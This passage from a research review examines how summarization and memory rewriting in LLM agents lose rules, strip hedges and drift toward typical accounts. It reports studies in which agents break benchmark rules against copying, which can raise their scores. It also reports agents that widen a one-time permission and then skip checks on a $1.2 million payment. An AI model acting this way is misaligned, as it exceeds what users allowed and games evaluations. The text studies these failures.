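Compaction removed nearly all of the rule's effect here, but keeping the full history did not guarantee that the agent would obey the rule. A short summary followed by the rule worked better than the full history.

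### Rules after several summaries

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) tracked 20 unusual project decisions through three compactions. They stated each decision once in an 88-turn conversation, as people do in ordinary work. For example, the project had to use Python 3.11 instead of 3.12, and the software had to retry a failed request 7 times instead of 3. More work took place between compactions. The reported figures are averages over five runs.

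| Compactions | Total compression | Decisions kept | Kept in part | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 17 times | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 31 times | 46% | 1% | 53% |

The first summary didn't completely lose any decision, so a check after one compaction would have been reassuring. Compression also increased with each summary, so the table doesn't separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of length.

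Zahn and Chana say that when a decision was lost, the model continued with the usual value, such as 3 retries, and gave no warning. This is to be expected, since they chose every decision to differ from the usual one, but they don't report how often it happened.

In another test in the same study, a model did report that information was missing. Zahn and Chana had it compress 2,000 drug measurements and then asked for 20 of them. It gave 8 correctly, said it didn't have the other 12, and invented none. A direct question can show the model that something is missing. An agent setting a retry limit gets no such question, and 3 is a sensible value, so the agent has no sign that it has lost an instruction.

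The problem also got worse with repetition in other tests. In Chen's test, the violation rate rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. Salle and colleagues tracked three rules in ProgramBench, a test in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The agent must not copy the original, use the internet, or build its version from the original's code. These rules appear only in the first message. Although the summary request included "constraints, or preferences that should persist", an average of 0.9 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.9 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth.

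Part of that rise probably reflects which models were still compacting late in a run. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 generally compacted much more often than Claude Opus 4.6, and their summaries left out more rules on average (2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 1.76 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.51 for Opus 4.6).

### Why task scores barely change

Salle and colleagues also found that compaction had little effect on most agents' performance. They varied the history length that triggers compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and ran agents on three kinds of long task: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding programs, and training small language models. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest, but its scores were similar. Claude Opus 4.6 went from about five compactions per run to fewer than one, and its scores were also similar.

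GPT-5.3-Codex was an exception. On the paper-reproduction task, it scored 0.38 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. The results for training small models varied too much to settle the question, and Salle and colleagues tested only a few tasks of each kind.

Scores on these benchmarks can stay steady even when an agent loses many of its rules. The goal is fixed, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent saves its progress in files, so after a compaction it can read its own code and run it to see what still fails. The score depends on the finished product. In ProgramBench, the score is the share of tests that the rebuilt program passes, so losing the rule against copying doesn't lower it, and an agent that copies the original might even score higher.

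The results changed when Salle and colleagues gave every rule-breaking run a score of zero. Runs without compaction then scored 0.03 below the average for their task, while runs with 32 or more compactions scored 0.28 below it. Long runs have more compactions but also more opportunities to break a rule, and each group had few violations, so this doesn't establish that compaction caused the lower scores.

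In real coding sessions, summaries also lose more instructions about how to work than about what to build. Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents, and found 269 instructions that still applied when the agent compacted its history. The next summary kept 81% of them. It dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but about six times that rate for those about how to work (35.9%) and what to leave alone (36.8%). A second judge model found more losses overall, 24.5% instead of 19%, and a similar contrast. Unlike a partly built feature, an instruction to pause for review between phases is not visible in the code.

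The share of rules that survive one compaction differs greatly between studies:

| Test | Rules | Kept after one compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inserted rules | 15 general rules | 17% on average |
| Wang and colleagues, bug reports and feature requests | 126 restrictions | 28.6% at most |
| Chen, different word limits | 9 company rules and safety norms | 23% to 88% |
| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | 3 rules against cheating | about 69% |
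| Salle and colleagues, SWE-chat | 269 user instructions | 81% |
| Zahn and Chana | 20 project decisions | 91% |

Compression explains some of this. Wang and colleagues' histories shrank by a factor of 182 on average, compared with 9 in Zahn and Chana's first round. The kind of instruction also matters. More than a third of the SWE-chat instructions described features to build, which summaries rarely drop, while many of Wang and colleagues' inserted rules were unrelated to the surrounding work. The models also differ, so 17% is a poor estimate for any particular agent.

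Agents do not always break a rule that a summary has dropped, and the evidence from Salle and colleagues on this is much less alarming than Chen's. On ProgramBench, agents broke a rule that was missing from the latest summary in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a rule that was present in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 29% of the dropped instructions that became relevant again (7 of 24) and 19% of the preserved ones (26 of 137). Both differences could be due to chance. In 10 of the 12 runs in which Opus 4.6 broke a ProgramBench rule, it did so before the first compaction, so those violations had nothing to do with compaction.

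These results are compatible with Chen's because the two studies measured different things. Every session in Chen's test ends with a request that conflicts with the rule, so the results show what can happen when a missing rule matters. In ordinary work, a missing rule often doesn't matter. Half of the dropped SWE-chat instructions never became relevant again.

The extra risk that an agent breaks a rule after one compaction is roughly the chance that the summary drops the rule, times the chance that the rule becomes relevant, times the increase in the violation rate when it is missing. For SWE-chat instructions about how to work or what to leave alone, that is about 0.36 × 0.5 × 0.10, or just under 2% per instruction. The last factor is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero or several times higher. A 2% risk would matter little for an instruction about how to split up a coding task,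 but it would be serious for a rule that protects someone's mailbox.

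## How plans become facts and guesses become certainties

When a summary drops a rule, the agent's memory has a gap. A model that rewrites memory can also add something the history doesn't support. It tends to describe a real event as more definite, more finished or more general than it was, and seldom invents one.

### Five kinds of unsupported change

| Change | In the history | In the note |
|---|---|---|
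| Dropped qualifier | "I am working at Corvida" | "The user works at Corvida" |
| Shifted date | On Monday, the user mentions a server failure from the week before | "Server failed on Monday" |
| Plan recorded as done | A car owner is learning about body modifications | He is transforming the car with body modifications |
| Invented cause | The user moved to Boston and has a new job | "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" |
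| Single event turned into a habit | During one clean-up, the user tells the agent to stop asking for confirmation | "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions" |

The server failure and the move to Boston are made-up illustrations. Models wrote the other three notes in experiments described below.

Shifted dates and confused plans also occur in ready-made memory software. *MemTrace* (2026) traces errors in the memory system EverMemOS, which sometimes mistook the date of a conversation for the date of the event being discussed. It also confused intentions, recommendations and completed actions. The system often kept the topic of a conversation but lost track of whether an action was proposed, scheduled, postponed or complete.

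### Dropped qualifiers

"I am working at Corvida" suggests a job that may be temporary, while "I work at Corvida" suggests a settled one. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of statements that differed only in this way and had them write a memory note for each. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed "is working" to "works" and left the other statement as it was. No pair showed only the opposite change, from "works" to "is working". Across all 11 models tested, 722 pairs showed only the first change and none showed only the second.

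The change was less common in statements from existing chat collections, where three models made it in roughly 17% to 33% of cases. But it can accumulate because it goes only one way. Once a note reads "works", nothing in it would lead a model to restore the doubt when rewriting it.

The shortened note is true when the model writes it, but another model may have to decide months later whether to rely on it. The evidence that the wording affects this decision is mixed. GLM-5.2 acted without asking the user on 64% of notes that said "works" and 40% of notes that said "is working". Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller gap, one model showed the opposite pattern, and others showed no difference.

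Words like "probably" have a clearer effect. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) had agents decide on access requests from an employee named Alice, using a memory that wrongly described her as an administrator. When the note read "Alice's clearance is admin", all five models approved 81% of her requests. When it read "probably an admin", two Claude models approved none and the other three approved 24% to 40%. Attributing the unhedged claim to an official system of record did not change the approval rate.

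The agents were therefore right to discount a hedged claim, but they could do so only if the hedge reached them. Mem0 and LangMem both rewrote a tentative remark about Alice as a plain fact in all ten of Kwon's constructed cases, while a store that kept the original wording never did. Ghafouri and Ferrara found a similar loss in chains of retellings, where half the hedges were gone within a few steps. Over a long chain, though, a very assertive text can also become more moderate.

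Kwon also tested conversations in which the remark had once been true. Alice had been promoted, then lost the role in a session the agent never saw. Both tools kept the promotion as a current fact, and the agent approved 69% of her requests with one tool and 75% with the other. When the correction came up in the same conversation, both tools stored it and the agent approved none of her requests.

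### One request becomes a standing rule

A summary can also create a lasting rule from something the user said only once.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with a phrase like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions. Across five Claude models, 69% to 94% of the notes stated a rule for the future. On a five-level scale of how much a permission covers, 93% of 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average.

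The user's phrase is a little vague, and a person might reasonably take it to cover the next few deletions, but hardly a company's payments. Liang and colleagues gave the notes to agents in new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, such as a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. The agents often went ahead without the check that would have revealed a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of episodes and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, compared with less than 1% for each without the notes.

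The wording of the note explains only part of this. Agents that received the raw transcript of the chore instead of a note also skipped the check in 10% to 60% of episodes. A model can broaden a permission when it writes the note and again when it reads it. How broad a note looked did not reliably predict how unsafely the agent behaved.

In another version, the user said "you should prioritize speed here". Only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to the task at hand. *HabitusMem* (2026) points to a likely reason why agents don't question such notes later. Memory systems store claims without the evidence for them, so a preference that a user has confirmed many times looks the same as one mentioned in passing. An agent reading "prefers speed" can't tell whether the user asked for speed over three months or mentioned it once.

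### True parts, unsupported whole

One way to check a note is to split it into separate facts and look for each in the history, but this can miss a claim about how the facts are connected. If the note is "The user moved to Boston because of the new job," the move and the new job both appear in the history, so both facts pass. Neither fact includes the claim that the job caused the move. The user may have moved to be near family and found the job afterwards.

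Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, show that a checker given only a note's list of facts can't distinguish supported links between those facts from unsupported ones, however good its judgment. Two notes can contain the same facts even though the history supports the link between them in only one. The checker receives the same input for both notes, so it must give them the same verdict. In a test of 512 notes, Qwen3-30B caught 16.5% of the unsupported links when checking facts one at a time, while Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.3-70B caught none. When the same three models judged each note as a whole, they caught between 60% and 94%, though whole-note checks have problems of their own.

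Liu and Zhao then audited 400 unedited, model-written notes from two public collections of long conversations. Each note came with citations to the passages behind it. Those passages alone didn't provide enough support for 42.5% of the notes from one collection and 51% from the other. Many of these notes just had incomplete citations, and Liu and Zhao found support for about 60% of them after adding up to 12 more passages from earlier in the conversation.

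About a fifth of all the notes remained unsupported after the wider search. Models did most of the judging, but people who reviewed a sample agreed with 96% of the verdicts. The search could have missed relevant passages, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

One of the unsupported notes concerned a woman named Sharon Brown. In the conversation, she hopes to establish a sports academy, and a separate passage describes her social network as supportive in general. The model wrote that she was already building the academy and that her network was supporting that effort.

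Other notes attached a true detail to the wrong thing. A man named Tim was learning the violin and had been playing the piano again for about four months, but the note recorded four months of violin. The cited passages seemed to support this, and only the wider history revealed the mistake. In another case, a man was learning to draw and was annoyed with his new phone, but the note described him as frustrated with his progress in drawing.

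Liu and Zhao broke a sample of 160 notes into 631 separate claims, and the history contradicted only 4 of them. A program that looks for conflicts between the notes and the history would therefore miss most of these errors, because the notes usually go beyond the history without contradicting it.

*TRUSTMEM* (2026) reports much lower distortion rates. In a system trained to write reliable memory, 8.08% of memory updates had a major omission, 0.14% had corrupted content and 0.01% had invented content. The judge, GPT-4o mini, counted only major errors, which might well exclude a change from "aspires to" to "is building". The two results are compatible if models rarely invent facts but often overstate them.

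### Four rounds of rewriting

Liu and Zhao also followed notes through repeated rewriting and merging. They measured how often a note gave the wrong time for an event and how often it gave the wrong status (planned, uncertain or already happened).

| Model | Timing errors, first write | Timing errors, round 4 | Status errors, first write | Status errors, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8.4% | 69.7% | 15.8% | 78.1% |
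| Qwen | 7.0% | 91.1% | 12.0% | 92.6% |

They call this trend descriptive, not causal. The number of cited passages, the writing model's settings and the set of notes all changed from round to round, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting.

Gemma's status errors also rose faster than a steady error rate would produce. If each of the five writes had introduced status errors into 15.8% of the notes that were still correct, and none had repaired any, the error rate would have reached about 58%. One error may make the next more likely, as when "finished" became "safely backed up" in the invented website example, or the later rounds may have contained harder notes. The rates also combine plans recorded as done with finished events recorded as plans, so they don't show whether the errors all went in one direction.

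*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of rewriting, in a test of agents that store lessons from past problems. Accuracy was 43.2% when the model kept rewriting its lessons in place, 50.0% when it could only add new ones, and 76.6% when the agent kept only the raw records of its attempts. Stopping the rewriting therefore recovered about 7 of the 33 points lost. Most of the loss occurred when the model first turned its experience into general lessons, often by grouping attempts that didn't belong together or drawing too broad a lesson.

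### Wrong notes and missing notes

To measure the effect of such errors, Liu and Zhao gave three models a correct note, a distorted note or no note, and kept everything else the same. On questions whose answer depended on the distorted part, the failure rate was 84 to 93 percentage points higher with the distorted note than with the correct one. On questions that the models could answer only from the note, removing it raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 points.

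These figures don't show that a missing note is worse than a wrong one, because the two were tested with different questions. Liu and Zhao also chose questions whose answers depended on the note, so large effects were to be expected. The test used only 39 pairs of notes.

The models failed differently when notes were missing than when they were distorted. Each model first had to pass a control test in which it recognized at least 80% of the time that a record was absent. So when a note was missing, the model could usually report the gap, and an agent can then search its files or ask the user. A distorted note gives the agent an answer and no reason to look further. In a separate test with ordinary retrieval, unsupported notes led to misinformation in 100% of cases for Gemma and 96.2% for Qwen. A missing note can still cause errors, as when the agent in the skincare example named the wrong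 brand.

A model may follow a false note even when it can work out the right answer. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory had come to associate Tuesday with doubling a number. Given an arithmetic problem, the agent recognized that the correct answer was 61 but doubled it and answered 122.

### How an error sustains itself

A false note can also prevent the agent from finding the evidence that would correct it. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls an online service, gets several timeouts, stores the conclusion that the service failed, and avoids it in later sessions. The fault may have lasted ten minutes, but the agent never makes the call that would reveal this.

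A mistaken note that a service doesn't work can last much longer if it discourages the agent from trying the service. Suppose one successful call would correct the note. If the agent would otherwise try the service in half its sessions, the error lasts two sessions on average. If the note reduces this to one session in a hundred, the error lasts a hundred sessions on average, and each consolidation in the meantime may restate it more firmly or build on it.

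An error can persist just because the model copies it from the old memory into the new one. *KEEPER* (2026) calls this self-consistency bias. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a model keeps rewriting its memory, a bad result becomes part of the material for the next version, whereas in a system that only looks things up in a fixed store, it affects one answer. The argument is conceptual, and the paper doesn't test it with an experiment.

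*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) describes an example from old logs of agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The agents attempted simulated household tasks. After each failure, they wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong and read it before the next attempt. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the program displayed the correct task at the start of every attempt. The agent learned only that it had failed, which could have happened whether it was attempting the right task or the wrong one.

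Dixit and colleagues found 16 tasks in which the reflections had mostly become near-copies of each other. None of the 121 reflections in these tasks named the right object. When they reran the tasks with the memory erased before each attempt, the agent solved two of them on the first try, compared with seven and eight attempts before. It still failed the other 14, so false memory was clearly the obstacle in only two cases. The somewhat newer GPT-4o mini also solved only two tasks, but it always named the right object, so confusion this crude may be a weakness of older models.

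Newer models still store false beliefs. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents to explore a simulated island for 30 hours. Only their files carried over from one hour to the next. In a later test, removing a false belief from an agent's notes improved its performance.

But one of these agents also corrected itself. It had recorded as a fact that a rock on the island could not be placed, but when it later tried again from a greater height, the rock stayed where the agent put it. The agent then tried to use the rock as a step toward the island's highest point, a use its old note had ruled out. Its instructions described it as curious and easily bored, so it had more reason to retest an old belief than an agent with a job to finish. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule can shape later work and then enter memory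 again, but it does not treat the growth of the error as inevitable either.

In a well-known early case from 2025, an independent developer, Joel Zhang, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro play the video game Pokémon Blue. The model is several generations old now, but long-running agents still use the layers of summary that its setup had. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the program summarized the history every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000. The agent also kept a list of goals.

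At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea, which does not exist in the original. Gemini several times became convinced that it needed the Tea and spent many hours looking for it. This error came from the model's training, not from summarization.

However, the agent's memory could keep such errors going. Google's report describes "context poisoning", in which false information about the game state got into many parts of the context, including the goals and the summary, and often took a very long time to undo. The agent would then pursue impossible or irrelevant goals. At one point it planned to walk in and out of a house, hoping the guard would move. When the same falsehood is in both the goals and the summary, correcting one leaves a copy in the other.

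Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini reviewed the agent's context for errors. Google's report lists this reviewer among the causes of the agent's fixations, perhaps because it was reading the same text, errors included. In a second run, the model was prompted to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. This prevented several of the false beliefs, but may also have deprived the model of knowledge it needed.

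## Convergence toward the model's default account

Gemini kept looking for the Tea because it had learned from later versions of the game what the guard usually wants. A model that rewrites an agent's memory has also learned what customers, projects and test runs are usually like, and it may replace vague details with typical ones. A single substitution is an ordinary distortion, but if the substitutions keep favoring the same result, repeated rewriting can turn very different histories into much the same account. The state these texts move toward is called an attractor.

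### A chain of guesses

Cognitive scientists worked out the mathematics of this kind of convergence before large language models existed. In iterated learning, each person learns something from the output of someone who learned it the same way. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) applied the idea to languages. Each learner hears some sentences, infers which language produced them, and produces sentences for the next learner.

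The learners start with a prior, the probability they give each language before hearing anything. They combine it with the sentences they hear to get a posterior, the updated probability of each language. Each learner then samples a language from the posterior, so a language with a 70% posterior probability has a 70% chance of being chosen. Griffiths and Kalish showed that as the chain grows longer, the probability that a learner chooses a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever language the chain began with.

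In an invented example, a support agent's notes record whether each customer is a private person (type A) or a business (type B). The model's prior estimate is that 80% of customers are private. Each rewrite is based on a report of the old record that gives the recorded type correctly 90% of the time. One customer is a business, and the first record correctly says so.

1. With probability 0.9, the report says "business". The posterior probability of "private" is then (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.308.
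2. With probability 0.1, the report wrongly says "private". The posterior probability of "private" is then (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.973.
3. The chance that the new record says "private" is therefore 0.9 × 0.308 + 0.1 × 0.973, or about 0.37.

The same calculation for a private customer gives only a 0.094 chance that one rewrite changes the record to "business". After *n* rewrites, the chance that the business customer's record says "private" is 0.8 × (1 − 0.532ⁿ), where 0.532 is 1 − 0.374 − 0.094.

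| Rewrites | Record says "private", customer first recorded as a business | Record says "private", customer first recorded as private |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 91% |
| 2 | 57% | 86% |
| 5 | 77% | 81% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% |

After five rewrites, the record contains almost no information about the customer. It lists the customer as "private" about 80% of the time whether or not that is true, which matches the model's starting estimate before it had any customers. The model used its evidence sensibly at every step, but the information was lost because each rewrite passed on a definite guess without recording how uncertain it was.

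What settles down here is the probability. Any single record can still flip from one type to the other at the next rewrite.

The long-run share of "private" records depends on how the two error rates compare:

share of A = (rate of B→A) / (rate of B→A + rate of A→B) = 0.374 / (0.374 + 0.094) ≈ 0.80

More accurate reports slow the process but don't change its end point, and only perfect reports would keep the record correct forever. If the reports were 99% accurate, the business customer's record would have a 21% chance of reading "private" after five rewrites and a more than 50% chance after sixteen.

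### Where a language model may differ

The result depends on assumptions that a language model may not meet, and several of them change the outcome a great deal.

One assumption is that learners sample, choosing each type as often as its probability implies. Suppose the model always wrote down the more probable type instead. With reports that are 90% accurate, it would copy every report, because "business" would be the better guess whenever the report was "business". Errors would then be equally common in both directions, and the long-run share of "private" would be 50%, as if the model had no prior. With reports that are 75% accurate, the model would write "private" regardless of the report, so every business would be recorded wrongly after one rewrite. Griffiths and Kalish likewise found that when learners choose the most probable language, the outcome depends on how much information passes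 between them as well as on the prior. A language model's temperature setting makes its word choices more or less random, but it isn't clear which kind of learner that makes it.

A language model can also copy "business customer" word for word, in which case it infers nothing and the record stays correct. Errors may also go in only one direction, and the formula above then gives a share of 100%, well beyond the prior. Something close to this may happen to some qualifiers, such as the "is working" that became "works" in Panthi and colleagues' test.

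The learners in the theory see only the previous learner's output, whereas an agent may meet the customer again. Suppose the model also gets one new observation of the customer at every rewrite, and each observation is correct 90% of the time. In the long run, the record then lists the business customer as "private" 43% of the time instead of 80%. The record is still often wrong, but it now depends on the customer as well as on the model's expectations.

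The final assumption is that every learner has the same prior. But an agent's operator may switch models partway through, and even a single model's prior depends on its prompt. For example, adding to the system prompt that the company sells mainly to businesses would presumably change what the model writes when a note is vague.

### Fifty rewrites under three instructions

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test for attractors in chains of language models. They looked only at whether texts that started out different became alike, and didn't assume that a model has a prior in the Bayesian sense.

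Perez and colleagues began with 20 texts written by people: 10 news articles, 5 scientific abstracts and 5 social media comments. They ran five chains for each combination of text, instruction and model. Each chain had 50 steps, and at every step the model got the same one of three instructions, which were to "rephrase this text without modifying its meaning", to write a new original text inspired by the one received, or to continue the text. The six models, all now several generations old, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

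In one of the comments, an angry Vietnam veteran told someone, "You are certainly no friend of mine". After 50 continuations by GPT-3.5, the text was a tender farewell to a dead friend. After 50 rounds of taking inspiration, it was an essay praising authentic relationships. The rephrasing chain was still about the quarrel and still mentioned Vietnam, but the writer now said he needed to end the friendship, although the two weren't friends in the original.

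To measure the pull, Perez and colleagues compared a property of each text at the start and at step 50 and fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

The slope *s* shows how much of the original difference between texts remains. The attractor's strength is defined as 1 − *s* and its position as I / (1 − *s*). In a made-up example, I is 8 and *s* is 0.2 for a measure of reading difficulty. A text that starts at 15 would reach 11 after 50 steps and 10.2 after 100. The attractor is at 10 and has a strength of 0.8.

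| Property | How they measured it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | A classifier's probability that the text is rude or disrespectful | Fell quickly to near zero; the strongest attractor |
| Positivity | A score from −1 to 1 based on the words used | Mostly kept when rephrasing; settled higher under the two freer instructions |
| Difficulty | An index of sentence length and long words | Could look unchanged after one step and then change dramatically |
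| Length | Number of characters | Shorter with GPT-3.5 and the small Llama model, longer with GPT-4o mini and Mixtral |

Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition, but the definition is easy to meet because any slope between −1 and 1 counts. A crude measure can also lower the slope when the meaning has hardly changed, since a synonym may get a different positivity score. Differences in the attractors' strength are more informative than their presence.

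Continuing a text produced the strongest attractors and rephrasing the weakest, with a difference of probably between 0.22 and 0.42 on the scale from 0 to 1. These tasks differ in more than how much freedom they allow, so Perez and colleagues also asked the small Llama model to write texts inspired by the original, with changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom again meant stronger attractors for every property except length. A higher temperature also strengthened that model's attractors, but only when it was rephrasing or taking inspiration.

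GPT-4o mini and the large Llama model had weaker attractors than GPT-3.5, the small Llama model and Mixtral. This might mean that better models preserve the original more closely, but six old models are not enough to establish a trend. When two models took turns in a chain, the attractor was often, but not always, between those of the two models alone. An operator who switches models therefore can't assume that the result will be an average.

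The result of a single rewrite poorly predicted the result of a long chain. When the models were told to take inspiration from a text, Mistral's output was less toxic than the small Llama model's after one step but much more toxic after nine. Someone choosing a model to maintain an agent's memory could likewise be misled by comparing only one summary from each.

### Ten levels of certainty become almost one

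Perez and colleagues measured tone and style, which matter less to an agent than whether its notes record how sure it should be. In Study 2, Ghafouri and Ferrara measured certainty on a scale from 0 to 10, using the same model and 100-step chains as for the library article. They wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. All ten had the same factual content, but the wording ranged from "speculative" and "tentative" to "biological certainty" and "mathematical fact".

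At the start, the average scores spanned 4.81 points, from about 2.4 to 7.2. By step 100, they spanned 0.60 points, around a middle value of 4.4. The four most hedged texts became more certain by 0.51 to 1.78 points, and the five most assertive became less certain by 1.29 to 2.60 points.

The texts began far apart and ended close together, which is good evidence of an attractor, at least for this model and prompt. Chains that began with the more assertive half of the texts still ended 0.25 points higher on average than the others. But the two groups overlapped so much that, assuming the scores follow a bell curve, someone guessing from the final score which half a chain began in would be right only about 59% of the time.

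Ghafouri and Ferrara note that the assertive texts moved further than the hedged ones and suggest that the model penalizes overconfidence more. A simpler explanation is that the most assertive text had further to go, since it began 2.8 points from the attractor and the most hedged began only 2.0 points away.

Moderate certainty may well suit a claim about sweeteners better than either extreme, but the levels of certainty in an agent's notes usually differ for a reason. An agent might write that one backup "may have finished" because nobody checked, and that another "definitely finished" because it restored a file from it. If summarization turns both into "the backup finished", the agent can no longer tell which backup to trust, even though the average level of confidence could be about right.

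### Viewpoints become frameworks

In Study 3, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with a text that described three perspectives on how organizations should handle personal data. It used phrases such as "some observers suggest" and included the claim that every approach has drawbacks. They then tracked how the text changed over 100 chains.

| Measure | Start | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original perspectives still present, out of 3 | 3.0 | 0.91 |
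| Texts that acknowledge trade-offs | 100% | 59% |
| Framework terms such as "pillars" or "key principles", per 100 words | 3.39 | 5.91 |
| Instructional wording such as "ensure" or "prioritize", per 100 words | 1.13 | 3.08 |
| Framework score from a model acting as judge, 1 to 5 | 1.33 | 3.29 |

Texts about what different people think often became texts about how the issue works. The perspectives mostly disappeared in the first 20 steps, while the framework and instructional wording increased throughout. Ghafouri and Ferrara counted a perspective as present only if the text contained at least two keywords for it, so they could have missed brief mentions.

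The framework scores at step 100 also clustered at the two ends of the scale, which the averages don't show. Their standard deviation was 1.88, close to the largest possible for their average on a scale from 1 to 5. If the judge gave whole numbers, at least 85% of the scores must have been 1 or 5. So roughly half of the final texts scored as pure frameworks, and most of the rest still scored as descriptions of people's views. Although part of the spread may come from the judge, which also gave varying scores to the identical starting text, the chains don't seem to have settled on one common form.

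The judge's average rating of advocacy rose only from 1.04 to 1.88, and Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the texts changed in structure without taking sides. That holds for the average, but the standard deviation was 1.46, which is possible only if some texts scored above 4, at the openly prescriptive end of the scale. Those exceptions matter to an agent's operator because the agent has only one memory.

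All the chains in this study began with the same text, so the study shows a direction of change but can't show whether different starting texts would end up alike.

Losing attribution may be the most practical problem for an agent. Suppose a note records that the finance team wants monthly reports and the sales team wants weekly ones. If summarization turns this into "reporting must balance frequency and effort", the agent no longer knows whom to ask or that the teams disagree.

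### Weaker arguments lose out

The study of political arguments (Study 4) shows another way that an account can become more conventional. As described earlier, how well arguments were preserved depended on whether they shared a text or were passed on separately. Ghafouri and Ferrara had classed half the arguments as strong and half as weak, based on earlier research into what persuades people. On housing, for example, affordability and neighborhood character were strong arguments, while environmental benefits and local democratic control were weak ones. They listed eight key ideas for each argument and counted how many remained.

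When four arguments shared a text, the strong ones kept 25% of their key ideas after 100 steps (about two ideas) and the weak ones kept 14% (about one). The strong arguments led by 7.5 percentage points on housing and 13.3 on the campus speaker. When each argument had its own text, the strong ones led by only 4 points on housing and trailed by 2 on the speaker. The argument about the university's reputation kept 38% of its ideas alone and 15% when it shared a text with the others.

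About the same share of ideas remained in arguments for the two proposals (19%) as in arguments against them (20%). The model seems to have been more likely to keep considerations that usually come up in these debates, whichever side they supported.

An agent's summary often has to record competing explanations. If a website keeps going down, the notes might list heavy traffic as the likely cause and an expired certificate on one server as a remote possibility. The chains suggest that the remote possibility would disappear first, even though it is sometimes the right one. This is an extrapolation from eight political arguments, and a model that knows it is looking for a fault might treat the list more carefully.

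### Changing one phrase in the instruction

All of these results depend on what the experimenters told the model to do. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of studies that use language models to simulate human groups, tests how much this matters. It argues that prompts often produce the behavior that researchers then report as a discovery. As an example, it repeats an earlier telephone-game experiment in which the prompt told agents to pass on a message "as accurately as possible".

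The new version used GPT-3.5 Turbo, 20 starting texts and chains of 15 agents. There were three sets of 100 chains. The first set kept the original instruction, the second had no instruction about accuracy, and the third had an instruction to be "as inaccurate as possible". An automatic measure compared the meaning of each message with the original, and a score of 1 means the same meaning.

Without the phrase asking for accuracy, similarity to the original message fell by an extra 0.011 per step. At a constant rate, this would add up to about 0.16 over 15 steps.

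Surprisingly, the chains without an accuracy instruction didn't differ significantly from those told to be inaccurate (p = 0.079). This doesn't show that the two conditions have the same effect, because the p-value is close to the usual threshold and a measure of overall meaning can fail to distinguish a shortened message from a false one. GPT-3.5 is also an old model and may not have reliably followed the odd request to be inaccurate.

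*The PIMMUR Principles* also criticizes Perez and colleagues' experiment because its agents only paraphrase a text and have no lasting memory to absorb it into. This is a reasonable objection to using the chains as a model of human society. It is weaker for compaction, where the model also has no memory of writing the earlier summary.

### From relaying a text to writing a memory

Results from prompts to rephrase or share a text may not carry over to prompts to write a memory. In some ways, a memory prompt should preserve an account better. It usually says that someone must continue the work from the summary, which gives the model a reason to keep file names and unfinished steps that it would drop from a news item. It may also explicitly ask for accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' prompt did, and the line about the VelvetEssence brand barely changed for as long as it was kept, which is much closer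 to copying than to convergence.

The number of rewrites matters too. Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains had 100 steps, far more than the 15 or so compactions in GPT-5.4's busiest runs. An agent on a single task might lose viewpoints at the rate seen early in the chains and never reach the later stages, but notes that an agent consolidates every night for months could reach them.

Other features of memory prompts could strengthen the pull toward the model's default account. Anthropic's dreaming adds new insights to the notes, and an instruction to draw general lessons gives the model more freedom than an instruction to rephrase. If Perez and colleagues' result carries over, such lessons should converge faster than the plain record of what happened, though none of these studies tested this. A prompt with fixed headings may also impose a framework in the first summary, a change that took 100 steps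 to build up in Study 3.

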